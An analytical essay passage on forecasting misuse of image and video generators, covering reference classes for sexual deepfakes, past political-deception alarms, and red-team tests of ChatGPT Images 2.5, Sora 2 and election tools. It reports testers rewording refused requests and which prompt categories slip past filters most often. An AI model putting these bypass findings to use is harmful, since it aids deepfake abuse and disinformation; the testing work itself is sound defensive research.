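The fullest published argument from a reference class is the December 2025 paper by Kamachee and colleagues. They argue that three choices by developers of image models led to large-scale sexual abuse, and that developers of video models are making the same choices:

- training a photorealistic model without effectively filtering out sexual content
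- omitting adequate safeguards after training, such as making the model "unlearn" how to produce such content
- releasing the weights

They conclude that a developer who does all three foreseeably contributes to harm that could have been reduced. They add that websites that distribute models amplify the harm if the sites do not find and remove abusive ones.

To find out which video models people were using, the researchers searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They ran the search on 8 October 2025 and found ten families of open-weight models. They then looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most offered no way to count anything. They chose six Reddit forums, three of them for sexual material, along with Civitai, a site where people share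 modified models and what they make with them, and an archive of Civitai models.

The table gives each family's share of the search hits for sexual material. The ratio in brackets divides that share by the family's share of the hits for other material, so a figure above 1 means the family is more prominent in sexual material than in other material.

| Model family | Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
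|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% (2.54) | 62.0% (1.50) | 94.1% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% (1.90) | 7.8% (0.89) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% (0.70) | 15.9% (0.67) | 4.9% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (0.04) | 5.9% (2.33) | 1.0% (0.17) |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 4.7% (0.46) | No data | No data |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 2.3% (0.30) | 4.0% (0.71) | No data |
| CogVideoX | 0.6% (0.08) | 0.7% (0.85) | 0.02% (0.61) |
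| Mochi 1 | 0.2% (0.05) | 0.7% (0.05) | No data |
| Cosmos | 0.1% (0.01) | 3.0% (0.83) | No data |
| SeedVR2 | 0.0% (0.00) | 0.1% (0.82) | No data |

Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion together account for 86% of the hits in the sexual Reddit forums, and Wan alone accounts for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai.

The claim that some models are *disproportionately* used for sexual material is weaker. Kamachee and colleagues make it about the first four families in the table, but only Wan has a ratio above 1 on every measure. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video are each below 1 on two of the three measures. Even Wan's share of sexual videos on Civitai is barely higher than its 91% share of the other videos there.

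The ten families also form a reference class, and a less alarming one than Stable Diffusion 1 and SDXL. All ten developers released their weights and none reported "unlearning" safeguards, yet at least five of the families attracted very little sexual use. Laplace's rule gives a 42% chance of a "Yes" for the next open-weight video model if the four families that Kamachee and colleagues name count as "Yes", and 17% if only Wan does.

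As far as anyone can tell from the developers' reports, all ten models share two of the three choices, so those two cannot explain the differences among them. The third is the filtering of training data, about which the developers published almost nothing. Alibaba's technical report contains one sentence on it, and CogVideoX's developers mentioned unspecified filtering by email. The developers of the other eight reported no filtering and did not reply to questions. Alibaba's model, Wan, has the most sexual use, even though Alibaba is one of the two developers that say they filtered. Its filter may have been poor, as Kamachee and colleagues suspect, or Wan may have attracted every kind of user because it was the best free video model.

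Their best evidence on filtering comes from images. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, then apparently stopped filtering it for SDXL after users complained. Searches on Civitai for three sexual terms returned more than 179,000 results for Stable Diffusion 1, at least 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for Stable Diffusion 2.

Some of that collapse happened because people abandoned Stable Diffusion 2 altogether. Civitai had 37,075 sexual variants of the first version and 186 of the second, a 200-fold fall. But the ratio of sexual to other variants fell only from 0.49 to 0.20, which implies that the number of other variants also fell about 80-fold. Stable Diffusion 2 was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, so users missed more than sexual content. But one Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned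 it because it couldn't make sexual pictures. If so, the filter caused part of the general loss of interest. Either way, abusers mostly ignored a model with open weights, which is the strongest reason not to use "open weights" alone as the reference class.

### How far the argument is a forecast

Kamachee and colleagues did not search for non-consensual imagery, because doing so raises legal and ethical problems. They assume that a model popular for sexual content in general is also popular for abuse. This is plausible for photorealistic models, and they saw no sign that any of the ten specialised in cartoons. But a model could be popular for generating invented performers and still be bad at preserving the face in a photograph, which someone who wants to undress a classmate needs it to do. The search results don't show whether a popular model is good at both.

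Search hits are also a rough measure of use. A single post may mention several models, and videos made in private may produce no hits. Some search terms, including "mochi" and "cosmos", are also ordinary words. If ordinary forums contain pictures of rice cakes and galaxies, those two models will look more popular there than they are, and their ratios will be too low.

The larger objection is that the researchers counted hits for models that people were already using to make sexual videos, months after the Internet Watch Foundation had reported a sharp rise in AI-made abuse videos. "Foreseeable" here means that a forecaster *could* have predicted the misuse from what had happened with images. That is probably true, but a paper written afterward can't show it, because its authors knew which parts of that history to compare.

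Grok soon provided a test. When Kamachee and colleagues measured discussion of Grok on Reddit in November 2025, it accounted for 12.7% of the hits in the sexual forums, and its ratio was only 0.58, well below Wan's. At the end of December, users on X began using Grok to undress women in images on a mass scale. A later version of the paper acknowledges this and concludes that closed models can also face severe misuse when their safeguards are poor. The measure captured only what people discussed on Reddit, where they had little reason to mention a feature that would soon be available with one click on another site.

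The argument yields testable predictions. If a developer releases a good photorealistic video model with open weights and no effective filter, people should use it widely for sexual material. They should use a model of similar quality with a well-documented filter much less for this purpose. The models must be similar in quality because people may not use an inferior one, whatever its training data. The comparison should also account for the head start of existing tools. Kamachee and colleagues point out that early releases shape what communities build on later, so people might rarely abuse a new model merely because they are content with Wan.

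They reject the conclusion that safeguards on later models are therefore pointless. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill, and small obstacles may stop them. They cite evidence from another field, where removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although anyone determined could still find the pirated copies.

### The alarms about political deception

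Other precedents suggest that forecasters should expect less harm than people fear. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan list earlier warnings that a new technology would bring a flood of political falsehood, the oldest of them from 1912.

In 1911 shops in Washington were selling tourists fake photographs of themselves beside President William Taft. Officials disliked the trade but had no law against it. The next year, according to Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos*, the authorities found such a picture on a fugitive wanted for human trafficking, who had reportedly used it to win his victims' trust. The Justice Department drafted a bill, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced it on 29 July 1912. It would have banned making or showing a "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of anyone without their permission, with a penalty of up to six months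 in jail or a $1,000 fine. The magazine *American Photography* called the bill indefensible, and it died in the Senate.

In September 1912, the New-York Tribune printed, as a joke, fake photographs of the three presidential candidates riding animals, with Theodore Roosevelt on a moose, according to PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025).

The case fits Kapoor and Narayanan's list less well than it seems to. The bill was a response to something that had already happened and had nothing to do with elections: a man had deceived his victims with a fake photograph. Criminals were also using fake photographs to abuse women. In 1891 a gang in Chicago was selling fake nude pictures of society women, and in 1905 another used "indecent trick photographs" for blackmail. The public argument was about a president's image, and according to Pessimists Archive, nobody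 mentioned these cases in defence of the bill.

The next example is OpenAI's language model GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full version because of concerns about malicious use. It listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. Nine months later, OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

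That sentence is weak evidence of a false alarm, though people have since cited it as proof of one. It came out on the same day as the full model, so it could only describe what people had done with the smaller versions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats, and outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Better evidence is that, in the following years, nobody documented a wave of deception using the model.

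OpenAI had partly meant its handling of GPT-2 as a precedent. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed "you have to generate" the evidence. This makes GPT-2 hard to use in any reference class, because OpenAI's caution may have influenced the outcome. OpenAI later considered that caution out of proportion to the model's apparent power, and explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it now prefers to release models step by step and learn from each one.

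In 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers on request, and within about a week someone leaked it. Many experts expected an explosion of scams and disinformation. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted otherwise, since slightly weaker models had been available for years and lies were already easy to produce. They also proposed that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use remained conspicuously absent over the next few months. A reader objected that the most dangerous operations are those nobody detects, so an absence of reports proves little.

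In 2025 researchers at Recorded Future found that CopyCop, a Russian influence network that impersonates media outlets, was probably writing articles with two uncensored versions of Llama 3, a successor to the leaked model. But Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes the network's tactics as broadly unchanged, with only marginal improvements. Those who warned that propagandists would use open models were right, but so far the models seem to have made less difference than they feared.

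Kapoor and Narayanan's list also includes the fears before the 2020 US election and those about AI photo editing on smartphones in 2024. None of the five alarms led to political deception on the scale that people feared, so Laplace's rule gives 1/7, or 14%, for the next one. This is probably too low, because Kapoor and Narayanan assembled the list to show that such alarms fail, and it would not include the undetected operations that the reader worried about. The estimate also depends on the outcome being forecast. American campaigns flooded the 2026 midterms with AI-made ads, so a forecaster who asked about the quantity of material, rather than proven effects on an election result, would now add a "Yes" and raise the estimate to 2/8, or 25%.

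### What OpenAI feared and what it found

The alarms show how often people worried about political deception, but not what misusers were doing instead. OpenAI could see some of that because, from June 2020, it sold access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API and monitored how customers used it.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had built its guidelines and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content. The company then stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of these uses, and it had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common.

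OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output as a safeguard, because earlier influence campaigns had used people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short posts boosting other misleading content might be the greater danger. The earlier campaigns were a reasonable reference class, but they relied on human writers, whose habits were a poor guide to what users would do with GPT-3.

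OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders can't tell how rare political misuse was. Medical spam is also easier to recognise than a careful influence campaign, which may contain nothing false. Still, the company had good reason to look for political misuse and had designed its systems to find it, so its surprise is more informative than the lack of press reports.

### A separate base rate for each kind of harm

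Forecasting "serious misuse" as a single category hides large differences between harms. Laplace's rule gives 80% for sexual material, which occurred with all three open-weight models apparently trained on sexual content, and 14% for mass political deception, which occurred in none of the five cases that raised political alarm. Combining the cases gives three occurrences in eight and an estimate of 40%, which is far too low for the first harm and far too high for the second. A developer using the combined estimate might also divide its safety staff evenly between the two.

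As with image generators, the difference is in the available substitutes. Simple fakes made without AI are enough for most propagandists, but not for someone who wants a sexual video of a particular person. Kapoor and Narayanan do not extend their scepticism to such imagery, which they call a real danger of AI, along with the liar's dividend.

Kahneman and Tversky noted that cases that look too different to compare may become comparable if the forecaster predicts a different quantity, such as the percentage by which a project exceeds its budget instead of its cost. Similarly, a forecaster choosing a reference class for a new modality can group earlier releases by what they let an offender do that was previously hard, whatever the medium. DreamBooth made it easy to put a private person's face in a picture, and instant voice cloning made it easy to imitate a private person's voice. Each may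 be a more useful precedent for the other than for another product in its own modality.

For some harms, such as fraud by live video call, the reference class may contain only one precedent or none. Laplace's rule then gives a probability near one half, which reflects only ignorance. The forecaster should say so and rely on other evidence.

### Projecting from incident counts

Forecasters can also count the incidents recorded each year and extend the trend. They often use Poisson regression, a statistical method for counts. Its simplest form assumes that the expected number of incidents grows by the same factor every year, but forecasters can let the growth rate change at some date and give recent years more weight.

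Small differences in the growth rate greatly change the result. Growth of 43% a year means a sixfold rise in five years, while growth of 62% means an elevenfold rise. The method assumes that incidents occur independently, but one popular app can produce hundreds at once. It also assumes that neither new laws nor a saturated market will interrupt growth. Above all, it predicts *recorded* incidents, so if one editor enters half the records in a database, a change in that editor's working hours will look like a change in misuse.

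Projecting from past growth can produce large errors, as the AI-linked reports to NCMEC show. If these reports had kept growing at the same rate as between 2023 and 2024, there would have been about 955,000 in 2025. NCMEC's first count for 2025 was much higher than that, and its current count is less than half the projection.

A projection like this may help a regulator decide how many staff it needs to process reports. It is of little use for a particular release, because the trend contains no information about the new model, its safeguards or who will have access to it.

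## What tests and harm-listing exercises before release can predict

Developers and researchers also look for evidence about the new model itself. They give it requests that it should refuse and count how often it fails to refuse, or they ask people and language models to list the harms it might cause. The numbers from both methods are easy to mistake for forecasts of misuse.

### Three ways a test prompt can end

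OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated 8 September, names one new danger of the company's image generator: its greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones. To test the safeguards, OpenAI wrote adversarial prompts, which are requests meant to make the system break its own rules. Software sorted the results into three outcomes:

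- The system returned a harmless picture despite the prompt.
- A safeguard blocked the request or the picture, and the user would have seen nothing.
- The user would have seen a picture that broke the rules.

The table gives the results for Sunburst, one of the model's two versions, in some of the categories OpenAI tested. The last column is for the previous model, ChatGPT Images 2.0.

| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown, previous model |
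|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other, including compromising fakes of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

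The overall failure rate fell by a third, but OpenAI reports that neither this difference nor the difference in any single category is statistically significant. Some categories were also small. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a sample of 39 prompts, which would mean that the fall from 2.56% to zero came from a single picture. With zero failures in 39 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

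The other two columns show that protection against sexual prompts came almost entirely from blocking, since only one in ten ended in a safe picture. The 0.52% figure would therefore be a poor guide to what people could make if OpenAI released the same model with open weights.

Blocking worked much less well for wrongdoing. Among prompts that did not produce a safe picture, more than one in five wrongdoing prompts got through, compared with fewer than one in 150 sexual prompts. These ratios are more useful than the overall rate to a forecaster who expects offenders to persist until the system stops giving them harmless substitutes.

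All these figures describe the model and its safeguards together, which makes them more useful than a test of what the model alone can draw, but they don't include any users.

### From a failure rate to a number of images

OpenAI warns that its figures do not represent how often such prompts occur in real traffic. A forecast of output needs two more factors:

unsafe images = requests × share of requests that seek banned images × failure rate

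Suppose people make 10 million requests a day, each for one image, and 0.1% of the requests, or 10,000, are for something banned. At a failure rate of 1.09%, about 109 unsafe images would reach users each day, or roughly 40,000 a year.

The company can measure the failure rate before release and use its existing products to estimate the number of requests, though OpenAI badly underestimated how many videos each Sora 2 user would make. The share of users who will seek banned images is the hardest to know in advance. The next table varies that share and holds the number of requests at 10 million.

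| Share seeking banned images | Unsafe images a day at 1.09% | Unsafe images a day at 1.64% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 11 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 109 | 164 |
| 1% | 1,090 | 1,640 |
| 41% | 44,690 | 67,240 |

The figures in the top three rows are invented. The last row uses the share of sexualised images of women among the pictures Grok posted on X. Not all of those images would have broken OpenAI's rules, but they show how far demand can rise. Switching from the old model to the new one cuts the total by a third, but the total varies several thousandfold depending on the unknown share.

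The failure rate may also differ after release. OpenAI chose difficult prompts, and many real users will make cruder requests that are easier to stop. But real users can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, someone who tried 64 times would have an even chance of getting at least one unsafe picture. In practice, attempts are not independent, and a filter may stop every version of the same request.

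OpenAI counts violations of its policy, which overlap only partly with harm, so even an accurate forecast of 109 unsafe images would not be a forecast of 109 harms. Someone who makes a gory picture and deletes it has hurt nobody. Content that passes every filter can still do damage, as it did on Sora 2 when volunteers discovered that strangers had put their likenesses into fetish videos.

To narrow this gap, OpenAI says it studied how harms appear in its products and moved from matching outputs against a list of banned categories towards an "outcome-based evaluation of real harmful-output risk". The new evaluation should predict harm better, because records of real use show what people ask for and which failures matter. OpenAI did not publish those records or any rate based on them, so outsiders can't check how well it predicts.

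The approach also works best for a successor to an existing product. ChatGPT Images 2.5 had the same users as version 2.0 and kept most of its safeguards. The developer of the first model in a new modality has no such history and has to guess what people will want based on how they used something else.

### NewsGuard's test of Sora 2

Outsiders run similar tests, usually after release. On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Sora 2 came out, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tried to use it to turn 20 such claims into videos. They used the claims that had spread most recently, leaving out six about named public officials because OpenAI said Sora would not depict public figures (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). If Sora rejected a request, the analysts reworded it up to twice.

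Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, including all five that came from Russian influence operations. It made 11 of the 16 on the first attempt. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts.

NewsGuard's headline rate of 80% is based on only 20 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The rate also depends on the analysts' choices. It falls to 55% if only first attempts count, and it would have been 62% if the analysts had kept the six claims about officials and Sora had refused them all. Each of these rates is a reasonable measure of something different, but a journalist quoting one should say what it measures.

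The 80% does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's own tests of Sora 2, in which the safeguards blocked at least 95% of prohibited material in every category, because the two tests used different requests. OpenAI tested categories such as sexual content and violence, whereas one of NewsGuard's videos showed a supposed Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company would not sponsor the Super Bowl. A filter would find nothing forbidden in that scene unless it could detect that the story was false. An OpenAI spokesman told Rubinson and Chomnalez that the company's policies prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud. That rule covers how someone uses a video, which may not be apparent from the request.

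Every claim in NewsGuard's test had already spread without Sora, which limits what the test can predict about how much harm a Sora version would add. In at least one case, a claim that immigration officers had detained a toddler, the Sora video was more realistic than the blurry picture that originally accompanied the claim. The added realism could have persuaded more people, but NewsGuard did not test its videos on viewers.

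Rubinson and Chomnalez also found three Sora videos shared as supposed evidence of police detaining and pepper-spraying antifascist protesters. The videos drew millions of views across three platforms, and many viewers seemed to believe them despite the Sora watermark. In the test, Sora refused four claims, including one that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. Anyone using the test results to predict which false stories would spread as Sora videos would have ranked this one near the bottom.

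### The Brennan Center's election tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group at New York University's law school, tested AI tools between February and August 2026, ahead of the US midterms. The researchers first presented six chatbots with false claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). All six rejected the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors.

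The results for pictures, audio and video were much worse. To show that someone could produce fake evidence at scale, the researchers asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts based on familiar election falsehoods. Most refused, but one wrote them, and the researchers gave the prompts to media generators. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, including depictions of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

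"A decent number" can't be compared with NewsGuard's 80% because it isn't a rate. Calculating a rate would also have required deciding how to count partial refusals. Ahmed reports that the tools often drew most of the requested scene but left out the incriminating detail. Counting such pictures as successes for the safeguard would give a lower failure rate than counting them as failures, and both choices are defensible.

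Ahmed and Doyle repeated the spring tests on six image generators in October (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). Only one company had made real improvements. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes when asked for evidence of election fraud, but now it produced cartoons. Meta AI drew a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to draw in April, although some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that Gemini kept an invisible watermark and that the remaining tools had changed little.

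The title of the October article therefore fits two of the six companies, and Google's change was partly in labelling rather than in whether its product complied with requests. But the retest did show that a product's results can change in either direction within six months. A developer's failure rate describes the system on the day of the test, so a forecast for the following year has to allow for changes to the safeguards.

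### What a high failure rate predicts

In all these tests, the tester makes the request, so the result is the probability that a tool will produce the material if someone asks for it. It doesn't measure how many people will ask, how many already have another tool, or whether anyone will see the material and believe it.

The 2024 US election shows that a high rate of harmful output in tests may lead to little harm in practice. In *Fake Image Factories*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reports that it gave 40 prompts to popular image generators, including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus, and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. That December, Tuquero (2024) concluded in *‘Not the AI election’* that AI had not defined the campaign. Both findings can be correct, because propagandists could get most of what they wanted from cheap fakes.

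Two years later, campaigns spent $187 million on ads that used AI. The Brennan Center's tests did not predict that either, since whether a generator will draw a fake ballot box has little to do with whether a campaign buys airtime. By 26 October 2026, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms. As EconoTimes points out, the count does not establish that AI produced them all, and neither the count nor the tests measured how many voters saw the material or changed their minds.

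Failure rates do support some narrower predictions. If a generator almost never produces a kind of material under determined testing, it is unlikely to be the main source of that material, as seems to have been true of DALL·E 2 and pornography. If the failure rate is high, the safeguards will not prevent the harm, so a prediction of little misuse has to rest on something else, such as a lack of demand. Comparing tools in the same test can also show what is feasible. For example, ChatGPT answered with cartoons, which made it hard for other companies to argue that nobody knew how to avoid realistic fakes.

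### Asking people and language models to list harms

A failure rate can only cover harms that someone thought to test for. Researchers have therefore studied using crowds, questionnaires and language models to help developers think of more harms.

In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) created a grid for each of five imagined systems, used for hiring, lending, moderating online posts, checking workplace messages and diagnosing disease. The rows were people or organisations the system could affect, and most columns were kinds of mistake, such as rejecting a qualified applicant. Each cell contained an unfinished story that put the reader in that person's place and broke off after the words "you may be harmed because". Ninety-eight crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 supplied the endings.

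This produced 4,113 answers, of which the researchers judged only 7% to be nonsense or not a harm. Crowd workers and GPT-3 listed about the same number of kinds of harm, but their lists only partly overlapped. For workplace messages, the crowd averaged 13.7 kinds of harm for each affected group and GPT-3 averaged 14.1, while the combined list averaged 19.2. Part of that gain came from having twice as many answers, since each story had three endings from people and three from GPT-3. Adding a second group of crowd workers might also have lengthened the list.

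Nine specialists in responsible AI who reviewed the results said they found harms they would not have thought of themselves. They also warned that, instead of thinking up harms, a team might have to read through thousands of them.

The grid is poorly suited to forecasting misuse. It focuses on harms caused by a system's mistakes, such as wrongly rejecting an applicant, but a sexual deepfake harms its victim when the model does what its user wants. In a pilot, some of the stories left open how people would use the system's output, and both the crowd and GPT-3 described problematic uses. Buçinca and colleagues wanted descriptions of consequences instead, so they made the stories more specific. For a media generator, the problematic uses might have been the most useful answers.

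*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool meant to help developers consider misuse as they write instructions for an AI application. It shows reports of similar incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, misuses and harms. The researchers tested it with 42 Google employees and compared it with a simpler version and a written guide made from existing resources. The applications, which included an email summariser and a maths tutor, all handled text.

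People listed about four more harms with either version of the software than with the guide. Working without help afterwards, those who had used the software listed two to three more harms than before, while those who had used the guide showed no improvement. Seven raters with experience in the field judged the harms that software users listed to be no more likely or severe on average.

Those ratings deserve little weight. Three raters scored each harm, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. On that scale, 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement. If experienced people barely agree on which harms are likely, one person's rating can't replace a base rate. The study shows that people list more harms when they use the software, but it can't establish whether the lists are better.

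*Farsight*'s warning symbol would also be misleading for a new modality. It becomes more prominent as the number of similar past incidents grows, so an application with few precedents would get a mild warning even if it were dangerous. The paper presents the count only as a rough proxy for risk.

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, come closest to a test over time. Their software compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents by features such as technology, users and type of output, and ranks them by relevance. They trained it on products and incidents up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following 20 months. In 85.3% of cases, a judge preferred its top-ranked incident to the one chosen by a simpler method that compares descriptions.

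This result does not show that the forecast was successful, because the language model GPT-4o judged only whether an incident was relevant to the product, not whether anything similar had happened to the product's users or victims. The researchers had also trained the software on GPT-4o's scores. On a sample of 50 comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with a human rater 86% of the time, but that rater was one of the paper's authors.

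Tang and colleagues had much of what they needed for a harder test, because their collection includes 1,688 incidents added after October 2024. They could have counted how many of those incidents involved products for which the software had highlighted a similar case, and how often it had flagged the same risk for products with no recorded incident.

### Stories about the future

Another approach uses stories instead of lists. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) proposes large-scale scenario writing to explore how generative AI could affect the news. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) instructs a language model to write a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, that shows a negative effect of AI in the media and leaves it unresolved.

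The instructions require a harm, so finding one in every story is not evidence that the harm is likely. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, because every added detail also has to come true. A story in which a named editor publishes a fake video the night before a vote is therefore less probable than the statement "a newspaper will publish a fake". Such stories can help a developer see how a harm might unfold and what to test. Nobody can yet check the ones set in 2029 against events, and most are too specific ever to come true as written.

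The harms an exercise identifies also depend on who takes part. *Particip-AI* (2024) reports that members of the public raised harms that complemented those in expert assessments. In the classroom study *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), teams filled in one of three existing assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot. The study concluded that such forms can help people imagine and reduce harms, but because the chatbot was imaginary, the teams' answers can't be checked against what happened after a release.

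Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans about 24 short scenarios involving a fictional chatbot. Participants widely recognised failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of problems that arise earlier, such as how developers collect their data. The researchers based the scenarios on incidents the press had already reported, so the survey measured awareness of known problems, not foresight. It still suggests that public consultations can miss the earlier problems. People asked to list the harms of a new video model may think of fake clips before a decision to release the weights, although that decision may determine how many fake clips there are.

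### How to score a list of harms

The evaluations of *AHA!*, *Farsight* and *RiskLens* considered how sensible, long or relevant each one's output was, but none compared that output with later incidents. Suppose that before a video model's release, a team with a written guide lists six harms and a team with better software lists ten. Five kinds of harm then occur, two of which the first team listed. The length of the second team's list doesn't show whether it predicted more than two of the five.

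| | Harms listed | Harms that occurred | Hit rate | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written guide | 6 | 2 | 40% | 67% |
| Software, if one of the four extra harms occurred | 10 | 3 | 60% | 70% |
| Software, if none of them did | 10 | 2 | 40% | 80% |

The software clearly helped in the second row, but in the third it only gave the team more to read. Researchers who count harms without waiting for the outcome can't tell these two cases apart.

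A fair trial would cost little to run. Before a release, researchers would seal each list of harms, giving every harm a probability and a deadline. A year later, people who had not seen the lists would classify the recorded incidents, and the researchers would calculate hit rates, false alarm ratios and Brier scores. The trial would have the same gaps as the incident records, but it could at least show whether one method predicts recorded misuse better than another.

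Current tools don't produce the probabilities, dates or numbers of cases that such a trial needs. For example, the software in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) asks a language model for only one specific risk in under ten words, with a category such as "Malicious Uses". That format is reasonable for a note on a brainstorming board.

### What official guidance and company policies ask for

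The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, as quoted by Li and colleagues, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. By that definition, a list of harms is not an estimate of risk because it includes no probabilities. Nor is a 1.09% failure rate, because it is the probability of an output rather than of a harmful event.

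NIST's framework is voluntary, and American law does little to make up for that. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group cited by EconoTimes, found that the United States has no framework requiring online platforms to carry out risk assessments or disclose information. According to Ahmed, however, California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to attach data about an image's origin and offer the public free tools for detecting synthetic media. These duties may help people recognise a fake after someone has made it, but they don't include forecasting how many fakes there will be.

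Developers also set rules for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for tracking AI abilities that could create new risks of severe harm. Its three areas are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, so it does not cover deepfakes, fraud or sexual abuse.

OpenAI applied the framework to ChatGPT Images 2.5 anyway. It gave the model technical questions about biology and cybersecurity, told it to write its reasoning and answer inside a picture, and graded the answer. The model did not reach the "High" threshold in either field, but OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution. OpenAI had named more convincing deepfakes as the new danger, but the framework has no threshold for deepfakes. For these, OpenAI reported the failure rates of its filters.

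## How limited access for testers distorts forecasts

Before release, the developer decides who can use a model and under what conditions. These testers' experience is often the best evidence available, but it differs from later public use in ways that make forecasts too high or too low.

### Who the testers were

In February 2022, about two months before it announced DALL·E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the model, Vox reported. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed, and that spring about 400 people had access: staff, board members, and academics and artists chosen by the company.

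OpenAI's later models had other mixtures of testers. The last column of the table is an inference from what OpenAI published about each arrangement.

| Model | Expert testers | Other early users | Reported amount of use | What they could not observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 23 outside researchers, from February 2022 | About 400 at first | 3 million images by 18 May 2022 | Commercial use, or use by people OpenAI had not admitted |
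| DALL·E 3 | Staff and outsiders, number not given | A small group on ChatGPT and Discord | More than 100,000 requests | The version in Microsoft's Bing |
| Sora | 20 named people and the company Scale AI, across nine countries | More than 300 artists from over 60 countries | Over 15,000 videos by expert testers, September to December 2024; over 500,000 requests by artists in nine months | The finished safeguards, for much of the period |
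| Sora 2 | Outside testers, number not given | None reported before the launch by invitation | Thousands of test prompts | A social feed with a million users |

OpenAI's account of Sora 2's testing is the vaguest. The system card's overview and the web page that introduces the card mention only "internal red teamers". According to a later section of the card, outsiders from the company's Red Team Network also took part, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were, which countries they came from or how long they had. Forecasters therefore can't tell how extensive the outside testing was.

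Small groups of testers miss some kinds of misuse, which makes their lists of predicted harms too short. Suppose one expert in eight would think of a particular way to abuse an image model. Even if the 23 researchers who tested DALL·E 2 had thought independently, there would have been about a 5% chance that none of them thought of it. For an idea that occurs to one expert in fifty, the chance is 63%. Experts with similar training do not think independently, so the real chances are higher.

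### The first three million images from DALL·E 2

Invited users make many more pictures than expert testers do, and data on their use look more like a measurement of real use. On 18 May, Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over 3 million images. Fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of the content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags.

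Reviewers confirmed fewer than 15 violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The Decoder reported the 0.05% flagging rate as a share of all the images users had generated, but OpenAI didn't say how many of those 3 million images had been downloaded or shared. If all of them had, reviewers confirmed at most about 450 violations, and if a tenth had, at most 45. The figure leaves out banned images that users viewed but didn't download or share, as well as any that nobody flagged.

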